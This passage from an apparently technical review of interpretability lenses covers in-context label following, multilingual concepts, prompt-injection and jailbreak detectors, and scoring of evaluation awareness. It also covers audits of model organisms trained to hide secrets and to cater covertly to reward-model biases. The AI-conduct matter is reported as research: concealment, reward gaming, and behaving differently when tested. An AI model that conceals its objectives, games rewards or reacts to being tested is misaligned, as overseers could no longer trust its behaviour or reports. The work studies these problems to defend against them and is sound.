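The late attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect in GPT-J. Removing only these heads raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, while removing only the late multi-layer perceptrons raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that copy labels from similar examples. In a toy dataset where vegetables carried the label "sport", one such head attended to the earlier "sport" labels when the model reached "beet". The researchers switched off the five GPT-J heads that did this most, about 1%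 of the total. They chose these heads using only the toy dataset, so the choice was not fitted to the test datasets. Across the 14 datasets, the accuracy gap between true and false examples shrank by an average of 38.9%, and accuracy with true examples fell only slightly. Switching off five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were false, switching off the chosen heads reduced the gap by an average of 15.1%.

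The model may not be making a mistake when it follows the examples, since someone who consistently labels positive sentences "negative" might want it to do the same. On one sentiment dataset, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", and the intermediate layers no longer did better than chance. Their accuracy with the original labels had therefore depended on the ordinary meaning of those words, not just on learning an arbitrary relabelling. The late heads then overrode that meaning with the pattern in the prompt.

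A developer who sees another name replace "Ono" as the top prediction can run the same kind of test by switching off late heads that attend to a suspicious part of the prompt and checking whether "Ono" stays the top prediction. Switching off random heads in the same layers serves as a control. The developer can also delete that part of the prompt and repeat the logit lens reading. If the probability of "Ono" still rises and then falls, the deleted text isn't the cause, and the logit lens may be giving "Ono" too much probability in the middle layers.

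The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of these models with the tuned lens. On a dataset about how pairs of sentences relate, accuracy with false examples peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. This is a little surprising because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output. It may have missed the later error because it was fitted to ordinary text, which rarely contains long runs of false labels. The pattern appears with both lenses, but the models all date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 20 billion parameters, so the layers and effect sizes may differ in current models.

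### English words on the way to another language

One word can also overtake another when nothing has gone wrong. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 models to translate French words such as "fleur" into Chinese. They chose Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are single tokens, so they could compare the two probabilities at every layer. In the 80-layer model, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word then led until about layer 70, when the Chinese word overtook it. They used the logit lens because the tuned lens would have hidden the English word, for the same reason it missed "Mars" in the toy model.

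Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They preferred this explanation to the idea that the model thinks in English and translates at the end, even though about 90% of its training text was English. They measured how closely the model's internal states matched the directions of words in the vocabulary, on a scale where a typical word scores 100%. The states scored only about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. The logit lens therefore missed much of what the middle layers contained, and that content need not have been English.

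Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt asking it to translate "book" from German to Italian and another asking it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any layer up to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to about 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers, "book" in Italian. The state therefore contained the output language by layer 12, before the English word begins to rise in the logit lens. This is hard to explain if the model first produces an English answer and then selects the output language.

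The researchers also averaged the states for one concept across several input languages, and the model translated the concept better from this average than from a single language's state. Averaging may simply have reduced noise, but even then it could help only if the languages' states had something in common.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that models make key decisions in English. They had four newer models write sentences in other languages and counted how often the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, the share was 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was built for 23 languages, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, words such as articles and prepositions rarely did. They also steered the models toward a topic while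 the models wrote in a language other than English. Steering directions derived from English sentences generally worked better than those derived from sentences in the output language.

Schut and colleagues argue that if the models used perfectly language-neutral concepts, every language's directions should work about equally well. This is a good argument against complete neutrality, but English directions may work better because the models use shared concepts that lie closer to English, or just because the models have seen more English and represent it more accurately.

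An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues adds causal evidence but doesn't settle the dispute. They asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The answer therefore depends on directions that the lens labels in English, but they might represent concepts shared by all the model's languages. A developer can debug a translation without resolving this, but should look for intermediate concepts in English as well as in the languages of the prompt and answer, and should not treat an English word in the middle layers as a mistake.

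### What the layer of first appearance means

The position of the relevant text in the input can also affect how an answer changes between layers. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave the 12-layer GPT-2 three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Kongmanee used the logit lens to record the layer where the right token first became the top prediction and the layer where it became the final choice. When the answer was in a middle document, accuracy was lower than at other positions. The right token first appeared about as early, but took more layers to settle, which recording only its first appearance would have missed. The study is preliminary and covers one small model with inputs of at most about 1,000 tokens, so developers can't use it to predict the layers where these changes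 would happen in a modern model.

An answer may also first rank top at a different layer from the one where the model computed it. In the arithmetic example, 21, 42 and 49 began climbing the J-lens rankings together and separated only near first place. If Gurnee and colleagues had recorded when each number entered the top 100 instead of when it reached first place, the steps might have seemed simultaneous. The layer where an answer appears also depends on the lens. On the sushi prompt, the R-lens showed "Japan" much earlier than the J-lens did.

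Belrose and colleagues found that the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. For each question in several test sets, they recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top prediction stopped changing. They then checked whether questions whose predictions settled in later layers were also those the model had learned late in training. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

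Information can also arrive from another position, and the two-step questions show how misleading this can be. The table gives the average layer at which Biran and colleagues first decoded the intermediate concept ("Lennon") and the answer ("Ono") on questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Concept, at the end of "Imagine" | Concept, at the last position | Answer, at the last position |
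|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

Someone who read only the last position would place the concept between 5 and 11 layers too late. In three of the models, the answer would seem to come before the concept it depends on. The averages cover partly different questions, because the researchers could not always decode both items. But in every model the concept was readable much earlier at the end of "Imagine", so it probably reached the last position from there.

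To find out when the model uses a concept, a developer can replace it with another concept at one layer at a time. Replacing "Lennon" should stop affecting the answer after the layer where the model has used it to retrieve "Ono". If replacing it at the last position has no effect at any layer, the developer should try the end of "Imagine" before concluding that the model never used the concept.

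## Scoring inputs and transcripts in bulk

An auditor with thousands of prompts or transcripts can't trace each one by hand, so they first have to decide which ones a person should read. One way is to reduce each case's readouts to a single score and review the highest-scoring cases.

Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC, or AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false ones. It equals the chance that a random target case scores higher than a random non-target case. Suppose two prompts containing attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three ordinary prompts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each attack with each ordinary prompt gives six pairs, and the attack scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, although their rarity matters a great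 deal to whoever has to read the flagged cases.

### Prompt injection as an unusual trajectory

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model ignore its instructions and follow an attacker's. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether an injection changes the tuned lens's prediction trajectory enough to be detected. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the lens's log-probability for each possible answer. With 36 layers and four options, this gives 144 numbers per prompt.

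The researchers fed these lists to two standard outlier detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each case from the rest, with fewer splits suggesting an outlier. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data is around a case with how crowded it is around the case's neighbours. The researchers trained both detectors only on normal prompts, so neither could be fitted to this particular attack. Their baseline was the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance (SRM), which uses no lens and measures how unusual the middle layer's state is.

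For each lens, the table gives the AUROC of whichever detector did better. This slightly overstates the lenses' performance, because a real user would have to choose a detector in advance.

| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | SRM, no lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
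| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
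| SciQ (science exam questions) | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens separated the two groups perfectly on five tasks, but SRM did so on the same five and on MC-TACO. The tuned lens beat SRM only on ARC-Challenge. The trajectory carries a signal, but on most of these tasks a single middle layer, read without a lens, carried at least as much.

The test was also easy in that every attack used nearly the same sentence and the normal prompts had nothing added. A detector might therefore have reacted to any unexpected sentence, and the experiment didn't check this by adding a harmless one. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which most real conversations don't have.

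### Newer tests against harder comparisons

Entropy avoids the need for a list of answers. It measures how widely a lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

In the first toy model, the entropy is 1.10 before layer 1, when all three words are equally likely, and falls to 0.83 and then 0.62 as one word becomes more likely than the others.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used logit-lens entropy to separate harmful requests from benign ones in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They calculated the entropy at every token of the prompt and counted how often it fell from one token to the next in Llama and Qwen, and how often it rose in Gemma. At a layer about 69% of the way through each model, this score had an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma, across six pairings of harmful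 and benign datasets.

They then replaced the benign prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." The average AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. A value below 0.5 means that the score usually ranked a benign prompt as more harmful than a harmful one. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They consider this less of a problem in ordinary use, where most benign requests are routine. But reviewers most need help with borderline requests, and the score tends to mislead them there.

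Another of their results suggests that surface features may explain much of the first set of numbers. On Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt at the first layer had an average AUROC of 0.930, almost as good as the main score. A longer prompt has more chances to reach a high maximum, so this measure could partly reflect length. The researchers leave comparisons with length, wording and topic to future work.

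They also chose the 69% layer because it did best on average in the same experiments. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues that the most informative layers differ between models and even between prompts to the same model, though it follows a model's states across layers without a lens. A layer chosen on one dataset may therefore do worse on another.

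In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran a stricter test of prompt-injection detection than the one from 2023. They gave two open models a task, such as summarising a document, followed by the document itself. For each model, 2,000 documents contained an attacker's instruction and 1,000 did not, and all the prompts had the same layout. Their detector looked for "fake", "injection", "fraud" and similar words in the J-lens output at the injected text, just before the reply, and over the reply's first 20 tokens. A simple classifier, trained on clean and injected prompts, turned the matches into a score.

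Overall, the J-lens detector had an AUROC of 0.811 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.711 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The results changed when the researchers separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it didn't:

| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield (a classifier trained on the state at the prompt's last token) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
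| Attention Tracker (how far attention moves from the task to the document) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Gemma, the J-lens detector was barely better than chance on the attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model is more likely to ignore an instruction it recognises as an attack, so a detector that looks for this recognition does best on the attacks that do the least harm. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention shifts from the task to the document, and the two other methods they tested did better on attacks that worked than on attacks that failed.

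A second possible explanation is that the detector uses tokens from the reply. When an attack fails, the reply often mentions it (one Gemma reply included the phrase "employs jailbreak techniques" about the user), so the lens may show suspicious words because the model is about to write them. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, since the obeyed and disobeyed attacks may also differ in wording. Either way, a low score from this kind of detector is poor evidence that a model has not been compromised.

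### Predicting wrong answers and bad sources

A score can also rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether each answer was correct.

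The forest's inputs were four logit lens measurements at each layer and position: the entropy, the rank of the token the model chose, its negative log-probability, and whether it was among the most likely tokens that together held a given share of the probability. For comparison, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

On TriviaQA, the lens measurements gave AUROCs of 0.747 to 0.847, depending on the model, while the models' own ratings gave 0.512 to 0.783. On MMLU, the ranges were 0.711 to 0.939 for the lens measurements and 0.501 to 0.629 for the ratings. The benefit of using the lens varied a lot between models. For LLaMA 2 13B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.847. For LLaMA 3 8B, it rose only from 0.783 to 0.790, and the model's own ratings were slightly more accurate at sorting right answers from wrong ones (78.9% against 78.2%).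 Labeling every answer correct would have been right 69.9% of the time.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the lens. Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the raw states, and on each dataset these classifiers were more accurate than the lens measurements for three of the six models. The lens measurements had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons, but they covered every layer, while each raw-state classifier used one layer at the first answer token. The tuned lens, available for only three of the models, did about as well as the logit lens.

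Measurements from the earlier layers predicted correctness better than those from the final layer alone, so the trajectory seems to provide information beyond the model's final confidence. But the earlier layers also supplied many more measurements, and the most useful individual ones came from the final layer.

The study's second question was whether internal signals could distinguish a helpful source document from a misleading one. For this, Liu and colleagues combined two existing scores. The external context score (ECS) measures how closely the state behind the answer resembles the parts of the document that received the most attention. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) applies the logit lens before and after each layer's multi-layer perceptron and measures how far apart the two distributions are. A large difference suggests that the model is drawing on what it learned in training.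 For a question $Q$ and a document $C$, the combined score is

$$\Psi(Q,C) = \text{ECS}(Q,C) - \lambda\,\text{PKS}(Q,C)$$

where $\lambda$ puts the two scores on the same scale.

The researchers compared each correct document with a copy in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Averaged over four models, the combined score was higher for the correct document in 79.2% of cases. The models' own confidence ratings were higher for it in about 20%. Guessing would get 50%, and the ratings fell below that perhaps partly because ties counted as failures and models that answer in whole numbers may often rate both documents the same. When the alternative was an unrelated document, the combined score was higher for the correct document in 84.3% of cases, compared with 78.6% for the better of two ways of asking for a rating.

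These comparisons show which of two documents is better for the same question. Someone screening a live system usually has only one document per question, so they would need a threshold that works across all questions. The study did not test such a threshold.

### Scoring evaluation awareness

The control-word score mentioned earlier is meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Gurnee and colleagues compared "fictional" and "simulation" with the 100 control words and averaged the result over the middle layers to get one number for any position in a transcript. They present the score as a proof of concept.

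To check the J-lens score, they used natural-language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal state into a written description. A language model then judged whether each description indicated that the situation was a test. The researchers had applied this method at the start of every assistant turn in a collection of audit transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, and it flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unexpressed awareness of being tested. On those 198 positions and a sample of 594 others, the score had an AUC of 0.853.

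This number measures agreement between two methods. Nobody knows at which positions the model recognised a test. If the autoencoders missed some of them, the J-lens score drops when the J-lens finds them. If both methods misread the same kind of state, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

Three further checks don't rely on those labels. In the first, the researchers steered the model toward "test" or toward "ordinary conversation" while it completed six sets of evaluations. The score rose and fell as expected in all six, though this may partly reflect how steering changed what the model wrote. In the second, they rewrote evaluation prompts to look more like real use while keeping the same task. The average score fell in all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. Some of the drop could come simply from removing words in the prompt that suggest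 a test.

The third check compared scores on sixteen sets of evaluations with scores on real use inside Anthropic. On average, twelve sets scored higher than coding sessions and ten scored higher than ordinary chats. The highest-scoring sets, which included a blackmail scenario discussed in a later section, were two to three units above real use. For the six sets that scored no higher than chats, the model may not have identified the inputs as tests, or the score may have failed to detect that it had.

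### Why most of the flags would be wrong

An AUC of 0.853 sounds useful, but only about 0.2% of the positions carried a flag from the autoencoders. Suppose an auditor chose a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest. Treating the autoencoders' verdicts as correct for the moment, the auditor would get

$$0.8 \times 198 \approx 158 \text{ correct flags}, \qquad 0.2 \times 93{,}802 \approx 18{,}760 \text{ false ones}$$

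Fewer than 1% of the flags in the full collection would be correct. On the sample of 792 positions used for the AUC, the same threshold would give 158 correct flags and about 119 false ones, making 57% correct. The percentage is higher in the sample because a far larger share of its positions should be flagged than in real transcripts, not because the score works better there.

A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope. The last two rows of this table are calculated from an AUC of 0.853, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The first row is the hypothetical threshold above, which is slightly better than that assumption allows.

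| Wrongly flagged | Caught | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 158 | 18,760 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 28% | 56 | 1,876 | 3% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 16 | 188 | 8% |

Flagging whole transcripts can raise the false positive rate. If an auditor flags a transcript whenever any of its ten assistant turns passes the first threshold, and errors at different turns are independent, the auditor will flag 89% of transcripts with nothing to find. Correlated errors would lower this figure.

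The score can still save work. A reviewer would expect to find about two positions that show awareness among 1,000 random ones, but about eight among 1,000 above the first threshold. The auditor could also run a slower method, such as the autoencoders, on only those 18,918 positions, which would cut the work by four-fifths but miss a fifth of the cases. If 20% of positions showed awareness instead of 0.2%, half the flags from the same threshold would be correct.

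Bulk scores are also good for comparing averages. Gurnee and colleagues used them to test whether rewritten prompts looked less like tests. Misclassifying individual positions didn't matter as long as the errors affected the original and rewritten prompts about equally.

### Checking a score on new data

A detector can learn to recognise a dataset instead of the problem. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Max Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts did much worse on datasets left out of their training. They also cite a case where the length or position of the text could explain a detector's high AUC. The transcripts an auditor keeps for the final test should therefore come from a different source from the rest. If there is no other source, each transcript should at least go entirely into one set or the other, because neighbouring positions in a transcript resemble each other.

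The new data should include harmless cases that look suspicious, such as the medical waste question or a document that legitimately contains instructions. It should also separate attacks that worked from those that failed, since the overall AUROC can be good even when performance on the successful ones is near random. Prompt length, a keyword search, the model's own confidence rating and a classifier trained on raw states are useful baselines. If one of them ranks cases as well as the lens does, the lens is not improving the ranking, though it may still help a reviewer understand a flag.

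Testing a threshold for rare problems also requires many ordinary cases. Even if a threshold produced no false flags on the 594 unflagged positions, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be as high as 0.5% (roughly 3 divided by 594), or about 470 false flags across the full collection. The auditor can get a better estimate by running the fixed threshold on several thousand ordinary transcripts and having people check a sample of the flags. They should also check a random sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the score missed.

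## Looking for knowledge and goals that a model was trained to hide

The evaluation-awareness score was hard to grade because the right answers weren't known. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model organism, which is a model they train to have a particular flaw or secret. They can then compare an auditor's answer with the truth.

Model organisms also allow a fair comparison between a lens and methods that take less work. One auditor can receive readouts from a lens, a white-box method because it uses the model's internal states. Another can use a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. If both find the secret equally often, the readouts were not worth the extra work.

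### Three models with a planted secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying they have it.

The "taboo" model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations of this kind, plus 150 examples in which the assistant refuses when someone demands the word. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The researchers made three of these models, one each for "gold", "moon" and "flag".

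The gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, was trained on 500 replies that suit a user of one gender. When asked about daily iron intake, for example, the version for women recommends 18 mg and the version for men 8 mg. Further examples trained it to say that it can't tell the user's gender.

The third model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a code that writes any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The hidden instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model was trained on about 43,000 examples to follow such instructions and on 5,000 not to reveal them.

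Before testing any audit method, the researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the taboo models to choose any word and give a hint about it, then had another model judge whether the hint fitted the secret word. All three kinds of model did about as well on these checks as untuned models given the secret in the prompt.

### What the auditor received

The auditor was a language model smaller than the one it audited. Cywiński and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B for the word and the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64, for the encoded instruction. They prompted the auditor with the kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated how close the best of the five was to the actual instruction.

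In each trial, the auditor saw one prompt and one reply. Half of the testing used standard prompts, such as a request for a hint, where the reply may give the secret away. The rest used direct prompts, which demand the secret and usually get a refusal. In some trials, the auditor also received a list of the top words from the logit lens:

| Secret | Layer | Where the researchers read the state | Words in the list |
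|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 32 | Control tokens that open the assistant's reply | 100 |
| Gender | 23 | First-person pronouns in the user's message | 200 |
| Encoded instruction | 50 | Every token of the code | Up to 10 per token, each with a probability of at least 10% |

They chose the two Gemma layers by testing several on separate prompts. For Llama, they used layer 50 because it was the only layer with a ready-made sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they wanted to compare with the lens. An SAE is a trained dictionary that splits a state into a few active features.

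One readout available to the auditor came from the "gold" model after the prompt "Clue me in". The list began with "gold", followed by "Sorry" in several spellings. Further down were "golden", "metal", "medal" and words for gold in Turkish, Chinese, Russian and other languages. A person would spot the secret immediately from this list, but would probably also guess it from the model's reply, which described a metal that is also a colour and that alchemists valued.

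### How much the readouts helped

The table gives the auditor's percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the encoded instruction, it gives the average similarity rating out of 100.

| What the auditor received | Word, standard | Word, direct | Instruction, standard | Instruction, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
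| Plus logit lens words | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Plus logit lens words from the untuned model | 19.4 | – | 13.3 | – | 51.5 | – |
| Plus words whose embeddings resemble the state | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Plus words closest to the active SAE features | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Plus written descriptions of the SAE features | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
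| Plus a reply whose opening the researchers wrote | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| Plus a user's message that the model wrote | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

On standard prompts, the lens doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word. For the control in the third row, the researchers ran the same text through the original Gemma model and gave the auditor that model's lens words instead. Success fell to 19.4%, less than half the rate with no readout. The lens words therefore helped because of something the secret training had put into the model. The control also shows that a misleading readout can be much worse than none. The auditor had been told that the listed words often include the secret, and it seems to have relied on them over the hint it was given.

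On the same model and layer, the lens was almost useless for finding the word when prompts asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse a direct request without using the concept of gold, but needs that concept to give a hint about it. Because direct questions rarely require the model to use its hidden knowledge, an auditor should take readings during tasks that do.

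The logit lens made the auditor's guesses worse for the encoded instruction on standard prompts. It tends to show the next token, which inside a Base64 string is probably more code. Comparing the state with the model's word embeddings, without the final normalisation and unembedding matrix, worked far better. With this method, "demonstrate" appeared at the token that completed its Base64 code, so the researchers could watch the model decode the instruction word by word.

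The auditing procedure may also have contributed. An auditor with only the prompt and reply could describe the reply's style directly, but one with lens words had to build its guesses from the words left in the readouts after several steps filtered out fragments and words related to the conversation. If the right words never appeared in the readouts, the auditor had little chance of a good guess, even when the style was obvious.

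On gender, the lens raised the success rate from 51.8%, barely better than guessing between two answers, to 68.2%. Its readouts often contained words for both genders. One list from a male model had "masculinity" in sixth place and "Women" in 38th. Written descriptions of SAE features did much better, at 85.4%. The gender results are an exception to the paper's conclusion that lists of words generally help more than descriptions because the secrets are so specific.

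All of these figures come from a single exchange, so they understate what an auditor could learn from several. If 11 separate readings each had a 68.2% chance of giving the right gender, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because every reading comes from the same model. More exchanges would also help an auditor without a lens, who could ask the taboo model for a second and third hint. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conversation might uncover these secrets, which makes it hard to show that the special techniques are needed.

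### Why black-box methods did better on direct questions

The methods in the last two rows of the table don't use the model's internal states. In prefilling, the researchers write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. In the other method, they have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model learned to hide its secret when starting its own reply as the assistant, so it may not hide it in either of these situations.

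On direct questions about the instruction and the gender, these methods scored above 95, while the logit lens scored 21.4 and 66.2. They are much easier to use than a lens because they need no access to the weights, but they require some control over how the conversation reaches the model, which many commercial services don't offer. Other black-box methods, such as sampling more random replies or filling the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets, helped only slightly.

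Success also depended heavily on the wording of the opening. The researchers tried ten openings for the gender model on a separate set of prompts, and the success rate ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. They kept the best one, which they could identify only because they knew the answer. Knowing the answer also helped them choose the layers for the lens. In a real audit, the auditor would have to try many openings and compare the results.

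Neither approach worked on direct questions about the secret word. With a prefilled reply, the taboo model rarely refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Prefilling worked much more often when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They suspect that training had suppressed the English token for the secret word but not its translations. This is another reason to include translations when searching a lens's readouts.

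### When the training itself leaves a trace

The lens performed much better in an earlier draft of the paper. Cywiński and colleagues explain in a footnote that they first trained the taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal patterns toward their secrets and made white-box methods "unrealistically effective" on the taboo model. For the final version, they trained the models again with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related chat.

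Their concern came from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which studied models fine-tuned on a single topic. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by pushing every state slightly toward baking. After training, the push still shows up, even on unrelated text.

To find it, the researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two states in the middle layer:

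$$\bar\delta_j = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big]$$

They then decoded $\bar\delta_j$ with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which copies a state into a second prompt. In the toy model from the first section, suppose fine-tuning adds (0.5, 0) to every state after layer 1. Subtraction cancels the rest of the state and leaves (0.5, 0), which gives scores of 1 for "Mars", 0 for "red" and 0.5 for "the". "Mars" comes first even if none of the web text mentions a planet.

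Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the kind of organism and the base model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. The logit lens gave weaker results. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers, and its top words included "cat" and "kitty". A trace can therefore reflect something the model inferred as well as words that appeared in its training data.

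The researchers then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified the general topic for 91% of the organisms when it had the decoded words, some text steered by the same differences, and five questions to ask the models. An agent without the decoded words or steered text did so for just 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent received high grades on specific details for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the second.

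Differences in setup may explain why the white-box agent won here, while black-box methods won on the secret-keeping models. The black-box agent here was weaker because it only asked ordinary questions and didn't prefill replies. The white-box agent also had the original model to compare with, and most of the organisms had narrow training of the kind that leaves a strong trace. Even so, the black-box agents did very well on the taboo models, which openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

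Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the advantage. In tests on three small models, adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent scored above the grade for identifying the general topic. However, the added text also made one of the models learn the intended false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

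An auditor should therefore ask how a model organism was made before relying on a lens's success with it. A production model is trained on many topics, so a goal it picked up in training may not leave a constant shift in its activations for a lens to find. Comparison with the untuned model shows that a word in the lens's output comes from the fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the word reflects such a shift or the model using what it was trained to hide.

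### A hidden objective on ordinary prompts

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model organism with a hidden goal, which Marks and colleagues had built in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and replies that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

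The researchers used three kinds of prompt. Neutral prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", had nothing to do with the biases. A second kind, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, touched on one of the biases, and a third asked the model about itself. At the start of each reply, the researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the middle layers.

The two words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often for those that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared in a comparison model trained without the hidden goal. The logit lens found neither word in the same states of the misaligned model, although it had easily found the taboo word. This may be because a model giving hints about gold is always close to outputting "gold", while a model writing a recipe for banana bread is not close to outputting "reward".

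The researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the readout consisted of words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily pass over "bias" or take it to mean social prejudice. The comparison model makes the task more realistic, because anyone with both models could list the words that appear in only one model's readout, and "reward" and "bias" would stand out. A developer usually has earlier versions of its models to compare, but an outside auditor may not.

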